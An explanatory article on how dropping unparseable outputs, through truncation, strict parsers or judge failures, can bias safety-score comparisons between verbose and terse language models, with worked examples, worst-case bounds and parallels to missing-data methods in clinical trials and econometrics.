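# How excluding unparseable model outputs can bias safety comparisons between verbose and terse language models

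## How a safety score is read from a model's text, and what counts as a parse failure

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model's responses to prompts are unsafe, such as when they give instructions for a crime or rely on a social stereotype. An evaluation may use thousands of prompts, so a program usually labels each output, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". Many evaluations drop the outputs that the program fails to label and compute the score from the rest. This does little harm when the dropped outputs are few or resemble the rest. But when one model has more outputs dropped than another, and those outputs differ in safety from the rest, the comparison is biased, and the less safe model can get the better score. The problem matters most when a verbose model, which surrounds its answer with explanation, is compared with a terse one, which writes little more than the answer.

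### From prompt to score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from NAAIMES (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), defines an "evaluation protocol" as the full procedure for choosing test items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its outputs. The guide mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal testing, but automated safety tests use the same steps.

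The prompt contains the test question and, in many evaluations, an instruction about how to format the answer. This instruction can vary even for a single test. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of model developers, compared the prompts that several software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. The prompt in one OpenAI library includes an instruction to finish with a line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter, while a template in EleutherAI's library includes only an instruction to think step by step.

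The model then generates its output token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) until it finishes or reaches a limit. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) allowed 512 tokens in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, a study of how to score multiple-choice tests. Some models need far more. According to Epoch AI, gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond.

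The next step, extraction, turns the text into a label. The method that takes the least computation is pattern matching, in which a regular expression (a formula that describes a pattern of characters) picks out, say, the letter that follows "Answer:". Molfese and colleagues tuned 18 such patterns on sample outputs, tried them in order and kept the first match. The main alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the output and writes a verdict. A judge suits questions without fixed options, such as whether a reply to a dangerous request helped the user, but its verdict is also text, so a program has to extract a label from it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), pattern matching labelled 80.9% of 62,808 outputs from six models, and a judge labelled the other 19.1%.

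The score is an average over the labels. For N questions, Molfese and colleagues write accuracy as

Acc = (1/N) · Σ 1[ĉᵢ = aᵢ]

where ĉᵢ is the extracted answer to question i, aᵢ is the correct answer, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. An output with no extracted answer never matches, so this formula counts it as wrong. If an evaluator counted matches with the biased answer instead, the same arithmetic would count the same output as unbiased. An evaluator can thus adopt a rule for missing labels without ever stating one.

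### One question, two answers

Gringras's study includes the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which uses multiple-choice questions to test for social bias. Some passages deliberately leave the answer open, so the safe choice is the "unknown" option. In an invented example, Robert and Margaret share an office, one of them has lost a client's file, and the model must answer who it was. The options are (A) Robert, (B) "not answerable" and (C) Margaret.

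A terse model replies "B", and a verbose model gives the same safe answer by replying, "I would not pick either person. A assumes that Robert lost the file and C assumes that Margaret did, but the passage gives no evidence for one or the other. Answer: B". The table shows what five simple extraction rules return for each reply, and for the verbose reply when the token limit cuts it off just before "Answer: B".

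| Extraction rule | Terse reply | Verbose reply, complete | Verbose reply, cut short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reply must be one option letter | B | no label | no label |
| The letter after "Answer:" | no label | B | no label |
| The first capital letter standing alone | B | I | I |
| The first option letter standing alone | B | A | A |
| The last option letter standing alone | B | B | C |

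The rule that requires a bare letter can't parse the verbose reply, and the rule that requires "Answer:" can't parse the terse one, so length alone does not determine which reply is excluded. The more permissive rules always return an answer, but it is sometimes wrong. If they return A or C when the model gave the unbiased answer, B, the reply would be scored as biased. The 18 patterns of Molfese and colleagues match both a lone letter and a letter after "Answer:", so they would read B from either complete reply and nothing from the shortened one.

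Gringras encountered two of these errors. In a comparison of two agent frameworks (software that wraps a model in a multi-step procedure), replies were single letters under one framework and prose averaging 765 characters under the other. The pattern used to extract answers matched any standalone capital letter, so it counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. This produced most of a 48-percentage-point gap between the frameworks on a factual recall test. Restricting the pattern to plausible option letters cut the gap to 15 points. On BBQ, Llama 4 Maverick often wrote its reasoning before its conclusion, and its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when Gringras scored the last valid answer in each reply instead of the first.

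Evaluators differ considerably in how strictly they parse replies. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of formalised mathematics, has one setting that accepts a reply only if it consists entirely of the word "aligned" or "misaligned". For school mathematics problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tries a list of patterns in order and, if none matches, takes the last number in the reply. This leaves fewer than 0.1% of outputs without a label, which shows only that the rule nearly always returned a number.

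### What goes under the name "unparseable"

A parse failure is an output from which the evaluation's extraction step gets no usable label. This definition covers several different events, and not all of them have the same implications for safety.

Truncation cuts off an output at its token limit, often before the final answer. *MindTopo* (2026), a test of reasoning about topological space, has a separate category for replies in which the model uses up its output limit on deliberation. Providers can also cause truncation. Epoch AI found services that cut replies off below their advertised limit. Occasionally a model repeats part of its own text until it reaches the limit. Truncation should be counted separately because a format check can miss it. In *ATLAS* (2025), a benchmark of difficult science questions, almost every model had a malformed-output rate of 0.00%, yet truncation affected more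 than 8% of one model's answers and more than 10% of another's.

The cause of an empty reply may stay unknown. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, lists its missing outputs question by question. Two of its models, Fable and GPT-OSS, returned nothing for a handful of questions. Ministral Base returned blank final answers for 22 questions, and the records don't include a reason for those blanks.

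A complete and coherent reply can still lack the answer line that the prompt asked for. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* attributes most extraction failures on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to a missing final answer rather than to the parser. Other replies give the answer in a form that the parser's patterns don't cover, such as a sentence where it expects a letter, or a label in bold type. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how models apply cultural norms, lists bold labels among such deviations. A person could read these answers easily, but some outputs have no valid answer even to a human reader. Four annotators read 1,000 outputs for Molfese and colleagues, and their reasons for finding no valid answer included reasoning that supported one option before the reply named another, and a letter paired with the wording of a different option.

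Refusals to choose an answer need particular care in a safety evaluation, because declining may be the behaviour the test rewards. Some refusals also parse without error. When *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, removed the images from some items, GPT-5 family models sometimes returned a well-formed data structure with an empty answer field and a note that the figure was missing.

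An API error may leave no output to assess, because the request to the provider's server fails. Epoch AI ran into rate limits and ten-minute timeouts. It scored API errors as failed answers in an experiment that compared providers, but it usually clears all errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases.

The parser's error message does not reliably show which of these events occurred. In *templar* (2026), where models wrote templates for radiology reports, 115 of 409 raw outputs failed strict parsing. When a model stopped partway through a text field and began a new attempt, the parser reported an invalid control character. Classifying the failures by the structure of the text showed that most were truncations.

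### Failures of the judge, and labels that are wrong

A label can also be missing when the tested model's output is complete and clear, because the judge's verdict is malformed, cut short or absent. According to *LeanReviewBench*, verdicts may be missing because the judging model does not follow the output instructions or because it reaches its context limit, the most text it can handle at once. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) excluded parse errors from its main results, then recomputed those results twice, first counting every parse error as "not harmful" and then counting every one as "harmful".

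How an evaluator can fix a parse failure depends on whether the judge or the tested model failed. The evaluator can rerun the judge on the same output without changing the evidence about the tested model. Rerunning the tested model produces a new output, which may be more or less safe than the first. Readers cannot tell from a bare count of "parse errors" which fix was available.

A wrong label differs from either failure because extraction appears to succeed and the output enters the score like any other, so a high parse rate does not prove that the labels are right. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) describes such a case in the classification of security logs. The evaluation script ran to completion, and only comparing the raw outputs with the format the parser required could expose the fault. Using a language model to extract answers does not remove the risk. Molfese and colleagues tested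 two versions of xFinder, a model trained both to extract answers and to flag outputs that have none. On 1,000 outputs whose reasoning contradicted their final answer, the larger version flagged 1.9% and the smaller 0.6%. On another 1,000 that argued for several answers at once, the larger flagged 10.9% and the smaller 0.9%. These results suggest why manual verification matters, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists its absence among the common faults of safety evaluation.

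### The rates and the rules

Let N be the number of outputs an evaluator requests from a model, P the number that yield a usable label, and U the number of those P that are unsafe. The parse rate is P/N. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes/no judgements by language models, 5,965 of 84,088 responses yielded no label, for an overall parse rate of 92.9%. Rates for individual models ranged from 71.6% (Qwen3 30B) to 99.95% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), so the overall rate is of little use in any particular comparison. Differential parse failure is a difference in parse rate between models or between test conditions.

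An exclusion rule drops parse failures from both the numerator and the denominator of a score. If U of the P parsed outputs are unsafe, the reported unsafe rate is U/P. A rate over all N outputs needs a stated rule for the N − P outputs without a label. It equals U/N if they count as safe and (U + N − P)/N if they count as unsafe. For example, if 100 prompts give 80 parsed outputs, 8 of them unsafe, the rate is 10% among parsed outputs and either 8% or 28% over all outputs, depending on the rule. *LeanReviewBench* uses both denominators, leaving parse failures out of precision and recall but keeping them in the denominator of accuracy.

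Evaluators handle parse failures in three ways. Some exclude them and report the rate among parsed outputs, as *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* does in its main results. Others count every output under a fixed rule, as *JMed48k* does by scoring refusals, parse failures and server errors as incorrect. Others try to recover the answer, as *ScopeBench* does by using more tolerant patterns and, for some models, repeating the request.

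Whether a model is verbose is a separate question from whether it is a reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out long working before its answer, usually within the same token limit, but that working may be hidden and the visible reply may be a single word. GPT-5.2 was a reasoning model in Gringras's study, yet switching from reading the first answer in a reply to reading the last materially changed only Llama 4's scores, because Llama 4 put its reasoning in the reply itself. Reasoning models also don't always lose more outputs. When *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had models sort 38,377 documents into categories, gpt-oss-20b, from a family of reasoning models, gave 9 unparseable replies and Mistral 7B gave 2,771. Hidden reasoning still uses tokens, though, so a model whose visible replies are terse can reach its limit before the first word of its answer.

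## Why verbose and reasoning models lose more outputs

An evaluation is more likely to lose a long output than a short one, mainly because the answer usually comes last and the token limit may cut the output off before it. A long output also contains more text that an extraction pattern can match by mistake, and an explanation can easily include the words for both verdicts. But length alone is a poor guide to which model will lose more outputs. In one recent test, the models that wrote the least had the highest failure rates.

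### Working and answer share one token limit

Suppose a model uses R tokens on its reasoning and A tokens on its answer, and the evaluator allows L tokens in total. If the answer comes last, the output contains a complete answer only when R + A ≤ L. Most answers are a letter or a short line, so whether the answer fits depends mostly on R. Two models that would give the same answer to every question can therefore have different parse rates if one writes more reasoning. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so a limit that is ample for one test can be too low for another.

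In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran six open models under a limit of 32,768 tokens, with eight attempts at each problem. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with reasoning on or off, and Althoubi tested both. The Olmo-3-Think models are reasoning models, while the Gemma 3 models have had no reasoning training. The table gives the results for AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier problems.

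| Model | Mean tokens, AIME | Truncated, AIME | Mean tokens, MATH-500 | Truncated, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 16,058 | 9.17% | 5,251 | 0.55% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 14,535 | 7.92% | 4,376 | 0.37% |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 17,983 | 11.39% | 6,105 | 0.55% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 15,914 | 10.28% | 5,155 | 0.30% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 5,005 | 6.81% | 1,200 | 0.88% |
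| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 3,124 | 4.58% | 878 | 0.30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1,527 | 0.56% | 859 | 0.10% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1,911 | 0.28% | 771 | 0.08% |

On AIME, the limit cut off 7.9% to 11.4% of outputs from the models that were reasoning and 0.3% to 6.8% of outputs from the others. On MATH-500, it cut off less than 1% of every model's outputs, so a truncation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test. A model can also be verbose with reasoning turned off. Qwen3-8B still averaged about 5,000 tokens on AIME in that mode, presumably because it worked through the problem in its visible reply.

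Truncation doesn't always produce a parse failure. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on reached the limit in 66 of 720 AIME outputs, but only 56 outputs yielded no answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, Olmo-3-Think-7B reached the limit in 21 of 2,400 outputs, and Althoubi's grader still extracted an option letter from all 21. The model may have stated its answer and then kept writing, or the grader may have picked up a letter from unfinished working, and a parse rate of 100% can't distinguish between the two.

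Safety evaluations can set far lower token limits than Althoubi did. In the main experiment, Gringras allowed 1,024 tokens for each of the six models, including GPT-5.2, a reasoning model. Qwen3-32B with reasoning enabled averaged 3,186 tokens on MMLU-Pro, and Qwen3-8B averaged 4,896. A question about a social stereotype probably requires less reasoning than an MMLU-Pro question, but this limit still leaves a reasoning model little room.

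Evaluators can also shorten an output after the model has finished it. Before the experiment, Gringras listed 29 analytic choices that might affect the results, including how much of each response to keep for scoring, from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. A judge that reads only the first 1,000 tokens may miss a harmful passage later in the response and still return a well-formed verdict, an error that can occur only when the response is longer than the cutoff.

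### Patterns that misread prose

In Gringras's comparison of two agent frameworks, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, the extractor mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter. CrewAI's prompts led to single-letter replies, which the extractor read correctly. Under the Agents SDK, the model wrote prose that could begin with phrases such as "I can determine that". No question had an option I, so those replies counted against the Agents SDK.

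The pattern caused errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to reverse a ranking of frameworks. A smaller gap remained after the repair, which Gringras also attributes to reply format rather than to a real difference in safety. The study's main scoring code already checked each extracted letter against the test's options. The framework comparison used a scorer written later, under more time pressure, that lacked this check.

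The extractor gave the misread replies a wrong label rather than no label, so an exclusion rule would have kept them all. If someone repairs the extractor to accept only option letters, a prose reply that never states one changes from a wrong answer to a parse failure. The repair can therefore lower the verbose system's parse rate while making its score more accurate. The repaired extractor can still misread replies, because the article "A" at the start of a sentence is also a capital letter standing alone, and A is a valid option.

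The difference in length came from the frameworks' prompts, so verbosity is not a fixed trait of a model. In a small trial, Gringras ran GPT-5.2 in a third framework, where the model works on a problem by writing code. When the system prompt included the benchmark's instruction to respond with only a letter, the model gave a single letter in all ten cases and wrote no code. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", it wrote an average of 8.6 blocks of code per case and reasoned in several steps before answering. Differential parse failure can therefore affect a comparison between conditions even when the model stays the same.

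Verbose answers can also be scored wrongly after extraction, when the program compares the extracted text with a reference answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. They used patterns and matching rules to score the replies on 15 tests, then compared those scores with labels from another language model, which human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the time. For each group of tests, they split the accuracy each model lost under pattern scoring into losses from parse failures and losses from faulty matching.

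On tests where the answer comes from a given passage, Gemma-3-4B lost 30.8 points of accuracy, almost none of it through parse failures. The Gemma 3 models followed the format, but their text after "Final answer:" was often too wordy to match a short reference. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-32B lost 23.8 points, only 0.5 of them through parse failures, and fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Someone checking only parse rates would have missed both losses. These tests measure capability, but a safety evaluation that compares text with a reference can fail in the same way.

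### Hedged answers and refusals to choose

Some outputs lack a label because the model doesn't choose one of the permitted answers. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or decides not to. The prompt told the models to give their opinion of that person in a single word, either "good" or "bad".

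The parser read the first non-empty paragraph of each answer. If the paragraph included "good" but not "bad", the answer counted as good, and the reverse counted as bad. The word "neutral" scored halfway between the two. Pires and colleagues excluded all other answers as invalid and averaged the remaining scores. Phi-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 2 13B had high failure rates.

Phi-4 often hedged. In the example Pires and colleagues give, it replied that the assessment "depends on various ethical perspectives and personal values" and then listed considerations. Even a human reader could not extract a yes/no verdict from that. The scoring rule discarded such replies, even though it would have counted the same indecision as 0.5 if Phi-4 had answered with the single word "neutral".

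Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to choose. In its sample reply, it said it could not judge the person "good" or "bad" from such limited information. The parser marked this reply invalid only because it contained both keywords. If the model had just written that it could not call the person good, the parser would have found "good" without "bad" and recorded a favourable verdict. Under keyword rules like this, a small change in wording can cause a refusal to be recorded as a verdict.

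Llama 2 13B did give a clear verdict in its sample reply, but the parser rejected it because of the explanation that followed. The model wrote that its opinion would be "bad", then explained that the person had shown a lack of compassion, an important quality in "a good person". This put both keywords in the same paragraph. The parser would have accepted the single word "bad", or the full reply with a paragraph break between the verdict and the explanation.

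Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 failed to give a verdict more often when the person in the scenario had refused to help, and also when the scenario left the costs and benefits of helping unstated. Pires and colleagues also found that failure rates varied with the names in the scenarios, which suggested different genders and regions. The missing answers therefore depended partly on what the study was meant to measure. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may hedge or decline at different rates, but a parser with the same rules would still lose their outputs in the same ways.

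Evaluators can reduce these losses by deciding beforehand how to label answers that fit neither category. Gringras's list of analytic choices has three options for partial compliance, where a model goes along with only part of a request: count it as safe, count it as unsafe or exclude it. For a refusal to respond, the options are to exclude it or count it as unsafe. The choice matters more for the score of a model that often hedges than for one that always commits.

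### Why the shortest outputs sometimes fail most

In Althoubi's results on GPQA-Diamond, the models that wrote the most tended to lose the fewest outputs, which suggests that length is not the main cause of parse failure. The last column counts every output from which the grader could not obtain one of the four option letters.

| Model | Mean tokens | Truncated | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
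| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 15,083 | 1.26% | 0.63% |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 12,415 | 0.57% | 0.32% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 9,458 | 0.19% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 7,219 | 0.19% | 0.44% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 1,922 | 2.34% | 1.26% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 1,363 | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 957 | 0.13% | 7.13% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 845 | 0.06% | 5.37% |

The Gemma models wrote the least and almost never reached the limit, but they had by far the most parse failures. Their typical mistake was giving a computed value instead of an option letter. Olmo-3-Think-7B wrote more than fifteen times as much as Gemma-3-12B and lost less than a tenth as many outputs.

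Even truncation did not consistently increase with average length. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models on five tests with reasoning on and off, keeping the parameters the same. In seven of the ten comparisons, the model reached the limit more often with reasoning off. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B wrote about a fifth as much with reasoning off but hit the limit twelve times as often.

The likely explanation is that truncation depends on the longest outputs, which can't be seen in an average. If 2.34% of outputs run to 32,768 tokens, they add about 770 tokens to the mean, or about 40% of Qwen3-8B's average of 1,922. Most of its outputs must then have been short, while a few ran until they reached the limit. Some of those few may have been loops like those Epoch AI observed, in which a model repeats its own text. Althoubi attributes the AIME results to models with longer reasoning reaching the limit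 more often. This explanation fits AIME, where the working itself often approaches the limit, but it doesn't hold for the study's other tests.

Within a single model, though, longer outputs may still be more likely to fail. Althoubi found that replies without a valid option letter were longer than other replies from the same Gemma model. The correlation between length and a missing option letter was 0.475 for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro and 0.280 for Gemma-3-27B on GPQA-Diamond. A terse model can therefore fail more often than a verbose one and still fail mostly on its own longer replies, which a comparison of the two models' average lengths would not show.

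Weak instruction-following explains many parse failures that output length does not, and small models are often the worst at following a format. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested Llama 3 models on questions about a given passage, parse failures lowered accuracy by 18.1 points for the 1B model, 15.6 for the 3B, 4.0 for the 8B and 0.1 for the 70B. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the three smaller models showed the same trend, losing 11.1, 2.6 and 0.8 points. The 70B model, however, lost 29.0 points because more than 60% of its outputs broke the required format, so size is no more reliable a predictor of parse failures than length.

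A parse failure lowers measured accuracy only when the lost answer was correct, so these figures imply that at most about half of Llama-3-70B's unparsed mathematics answers were right. Qwen3-32B broke the format in around 20% of its mathematics outputs but lost only 2.6 points, which suggests that about one in eight of its unparsed answers was right. One possible reason is that a formatting error leaves a correct answer in the output, whereas truncation often removes it, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens. Two models with high failure rates may therefore be losing different kinds of output.

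Judge models can also fail to follow the required format. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) asked seven open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to decide whether a response agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 responses ten times under each of three prompts. Of the 52,500 resulting judgments, 94.2% contained a usable verdict.

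The missing verdicts were concentrated in a small share of the combinations of response, model and prompt. Of Zhang and Martinez's 5,250 combinations, 204 produced fewer than three usable verdicts in ten attempts. Each of these lost at least eight verdicts, so together they account for more than half of all the missing ones. If every judgment had carried the same 5.8% risk of failure, a combination would almost never have lost eight of its ten verdicts. Instead, the same combinations failed repeatedly, even though the models sampled each verdict afresh. The effect on the results was modest in this case. A judge's total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) changed by at most 0.061, whether Zhang and Martinez counted the missing verdicts as positive, counted them as negative or dropped them.

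An evaluator's rules can instead put the terse model at a disadvantage. Gringras's list of analytic choices also includes a minimum response length of 0, 10 or 50 characters. A minimum of 10 would discard every one-letter answer, including the CrewAI replies that the extractor read correctly, and keep the prose replies that the extractor misread.

Length predicts failure well when the token limit is close to what the task requires, as on AIME, or when the parser searches an explanation for keywords, as it did with Llama 2 13B. When the limit is high and the parser accepts only an exact format, instruction-following matters more, and a terse model such as Gemma-3-12B can lose the most outputs. An evaluator can tell the two situations apart by recording why each output ended. If most of the unparsed outputs stopped at the limit, a higher limit may recover them. If the model finished them normally,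 a higher limit won't help, because the fault lies in the prompt, the parser or the model's handling of the format.

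## How dropping outputs changes a comparison, with a worked example

Dropping outputs biases a model's safety score only if the dropped outputs are, on average, more or less safe than the rest. A model that loses 40% of its outputs can therefore still get an accurate score, while one that loses 10% can get a badly wrong one. An evaluator usually doesn't know how safe the missing outputs were.

### The error in one score and in a comparison

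Let p be a model's parse rate, u the unsafe rate among its parsed outputs and m the unsafe rate among its unparsed outputs. Of N outputs, pN yield a label and (1 − p)N do not. The parsed group contains pN·u unsafe outputs and the unparsed group contains (1 − p)N·m. Adding these and dividing by N gives the rate over all outputs, R:

R = p·u + (1 − p)·m

This follows from the law of total probability and holds whenever each output is either safe or unsafe, even if nobody knows which. A blank reply is not obviously safe or unsafe, so the evaluator needs a rule that assigns it a value before m is defined.

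An exclusion rule reports u in place of R. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

u − R = (1 − p)·(u − m)

If the missing outputs are less safe than the parsed ones, the error is negative and the model looks safer than it is. If the missing outputs are safer, the model looks less safe than it is. The error is zero when every output parses or when m equals u.

For two models, V and T, the error in the reported difference (V's score minus T's) is V's error minus T's:

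(1 − pᵥ)·(uᵥ − mᵥ) − (1 − pₜ)·(uₜ − mₜ)

### An invented comparison

In an invented example, an evaluator gives the same 1,000 prompts to a terse model, T, and a verbose model, V. The evaluator can parse 990 of T's outputs, 99 of them unsafe, and 600 of V's, 48 of them unsafe. If the evaluator excludes the unparseable outputs, the unsafe rate is 10.0% for T and 8.0% for V, so V looks safer by two percentage points.

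T is missing only ten outputs, too few to change its score much, but V is missing 400. The table shows V's rate over all outputs for four possible values of m.

| Unsafe rate among V's 400 unparsed outputs | V's unsafe outputs in total | V's rate over all outputs | Error of the reported 8.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56 | 5.6% | 2.4 points too high |
| 8% | 80 | 8.0% | none |
| 13% | 100 | 10.0% | 2.0 points too low |
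| 25% | 148 | 14.8% | 6.8 points too low |

The evaluator would report 8.0% in all four cases. V is safer than its score indicates at 2%, but at 25% it is clearly less safe than T, and the exclusion rule ranks the two models in the wrong order.

The 8% row also shows that unequal parse rates alone do not bias a comparison, since V's score is correct there even though V lost forty times as many outputs as T. Equal parse rates do not prevent bias either. If T had also lost 400 outputs, unsafe at the same 10% as its parsed ones, while V's missing outputs were unsafe at 25%, the comparison would still be wrong by 6.8 points. If both models' missing outputs instead had an unsafe rate 17 points higher than their parsed ones, both scores would be 6.8 points too low and the difference between them would be correct.

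The same problem arises in clinical trials when patients drop out before researchers can measure their outcomes. Bell, Kenward and colleagues (2013), in *Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials*, simulated 10,000 trials with 200 participants each and a known effect of treatment on quality of life. They then removed some participants and tried several methods of analysis, including complete-case analysis, which uses only the participants who remain. This is like comparing models using only their parsed outputs.

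When dropout was unrelated to quality of life, losing 20% of the treatment group and 40% of the control group did not bias the complete-case results. When both groups lost 30%, the errors cancelled if the participants who left both groups had poor quality of life, but complete-case analysis underestimated the effect by as much as 80% if the treatment group lost people who were doing well and the control group lost people who were doing badly.

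Bell and colleagues also used data from a kidney cancer trial, filling in the missing outcomes to create a complete dataset for comparison. In that dataset, average quality of life differed by 7.2 points between the two treatments. Deleting outcomes for 25% of the control group and 51% of the experimental group reduced the complete-case estimate to 2.0. Swapping the two percentages raised it to 12.5. The same exclusion rule can therefore hide a difference or exaggerate it, depending on which group loses more outcomes.

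### Worst-case bounds and the flip point

The evaluator doesn't know m, but it can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting these two values into the formula for R gives the worst-case bounds:

p·u ≤ R ≤ p·u + (1 − p)

The lower bound counts every missing output as safe, and the upper bound counts every one as unsafe. The distance between them is 1 − p, the share of missing outputs. The bounds are 9.9% and 10.9% for T, and 4.8% and 44.8% for V. T's range lies inside V's, so the labels alone cannot show which model is safer. V's unsafe rate could be 6.1 points lower than T's (4.8% against 10.9%) or 34.9 points higher (44.8% against 9.9%).

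The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, restates his original problem. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but they can find only some of them to interview again. Those second interviews don't show whether the missing people have homes. Molinari proves that the bounds are "sharp", meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data, so nobody can narrow the range without adding an assumption.

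The usual objection is that the range is too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used the idea for surveys with missing answers in 1953, then abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, replies that a wide range accurately describes what the data can support, and that researchers should accept the weaker conclusion it allows. The objection is partly valid for V, whose upper bound requires all 400 missing outputs to be unsafe when only 8% of the parsed ones are, but it doesn't apply to T, whose range is one point wide.

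The bounds are easier to judge in terms of the flip point, which is the unsafe rate among V's 400 missing outputs at which the two models tie. If that rate is m, V has 48 + 400m unsafe outputs in total. T has between 99 and 109, depending on its ten missing labels. The models therefore tie at m = 12.75% if all ten are safe, and at m = 15.25% if all ten are unsafe. Whatever T's missing labels are, V is safer if m is below 12.75% and T is safer if m is above 15.25%. Between those values, the ranking depends on T's ten missing labels.

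V's missing outputs would therefore need to be unsafe about 1.6 to 1.9 times as often as its parsed ones to reverse the ranking. An evaluator can look for evidence that this is plausible or not, for instance by reading a sample of the missing outputs. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes it as finding how strong the missingness would have to be to explain away an observed effect. Liublinska and Rubin, in *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, trace the approach to work from 2009 and offer graphs that show together the conclusions drawn under many assumptions about the missing outcomes.

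### Why a confidence interval does not cover this error

A confidence interval measures how much a score might vary if the evaluator repeated the same procedure on another sample of prompts. Under the standard normal approximation, the 95% interval for V's 8.0% is 5.8% to 10.2%. V's rate over all outputs could be 5.6% or 14.8%, both of which are outside that interval.

The calculation uses only the 600 parsed outputs, 48 of them unsafe, as though the evaluator had never requested the other 400. Losing those 400 widens the interval only by reducing the sample size. With 1,000 labels and the same unsafe rate, the margin would be 1.7 points on either side instead of 2.2. The formula does not account for the possibility that the missing outputs differ from the rest.

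Adding prompts makes matters worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 100,000 prompts and the same rates, V's interval would run from 7.8% to 8.2%, but its worst-case bounds would still be 4.8% and 44.8%, because parse failures would increase in proportion to parsed outputs. Economists call this an identification problem, as distinct from the statistical imprecision caused by a small sample. Molinari notes that a larger sample reduces imprecision, but only different and better data, such as data with fewer missing values, can reduce an identification problem. For V, that could mean raising the token limit or repairing the parser.

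The bounds also have sampling error, since the evaluator estimates p and u from a limited number of prompts. T's range of 9.9% to 10.9% accounts for its ten missing labels, but not for the chance that another 1,000 prompts would have produced a different number of unsafe outputs. For a model with few parse failures, such as T, this sampling error is larger than the uncertainty from missing labels, but for V it is much smaller.

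### How exclusion changes the set of prompts

Giving both models the same prompts should make the comparison fair, but after exclusion, T's score covers 990 prompts and V's covers 600. The table divides the original 1,000 prompts by which models' outputs parsed.

| Outputs that parsed | Prompts | T's unsafe outputs | V's unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 595 | 42 (7.1%) | 47 (7.9%) |
| Only T's | 395 | 57 (14.4%) | unknown |
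| Only V's | 5 | unknown | 1 |
| Neither | 5 | unknown | unknown |

T was unsafe on 14.4% of the 395 prompts where only V's output failed to parse, about twice its rate of 7.1% on prompts where both models' outputs parsed. By this measure, V's parse failures fell mostly on harder prompts. T's reported unsafe rate of 10.0% includes those 395 prompts, while V's reported 8.0% excludes them.

The 595 prompts in the first row are the common subset. On these, T is slightly safer than V, which reverses the reported ranking. Nearly all of the change comes from T, whose unsafe rate falls from 10.0% to 7.1% once the evaluator removes the prompts that V lost, while V's rate barely changes. V therefore appeared safer because of which prompts remained in its score, not because it answered the same prompts more safely. However, a difference of five unsafe outputs in 595 could be due to chance, so the common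 subset is better evidence against V's reported lead than for a lead by T.

This problem arises because the model affects which outputs the evaluator keeps. Economists have a standard way to describe the problem in randomised experiments. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) defines two potential responses to a follow-up survey for each participant, which are whether that person would respond with the treatment and whether they would respond without it. Random assignment makes the treatment and control groups comparable at the start, but if the treatment affects who responds, the respondents in the two groups may differ.

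In a model comparison, prompts are like the participants in a trial, and a parseable output is like a survey response. The common subset corresponds to the "always-responders", the people who would answer the survey whichever group they were in. Researchers never observe both potential responses for the same person, so they need further assumptions to get results for this group. One method Ghanem and colleagues discuss assumes that the treatment pushes everyone's response in the same direction. An evaluator who runs both models on every prompt can see directly which prompts belong to the common subset.

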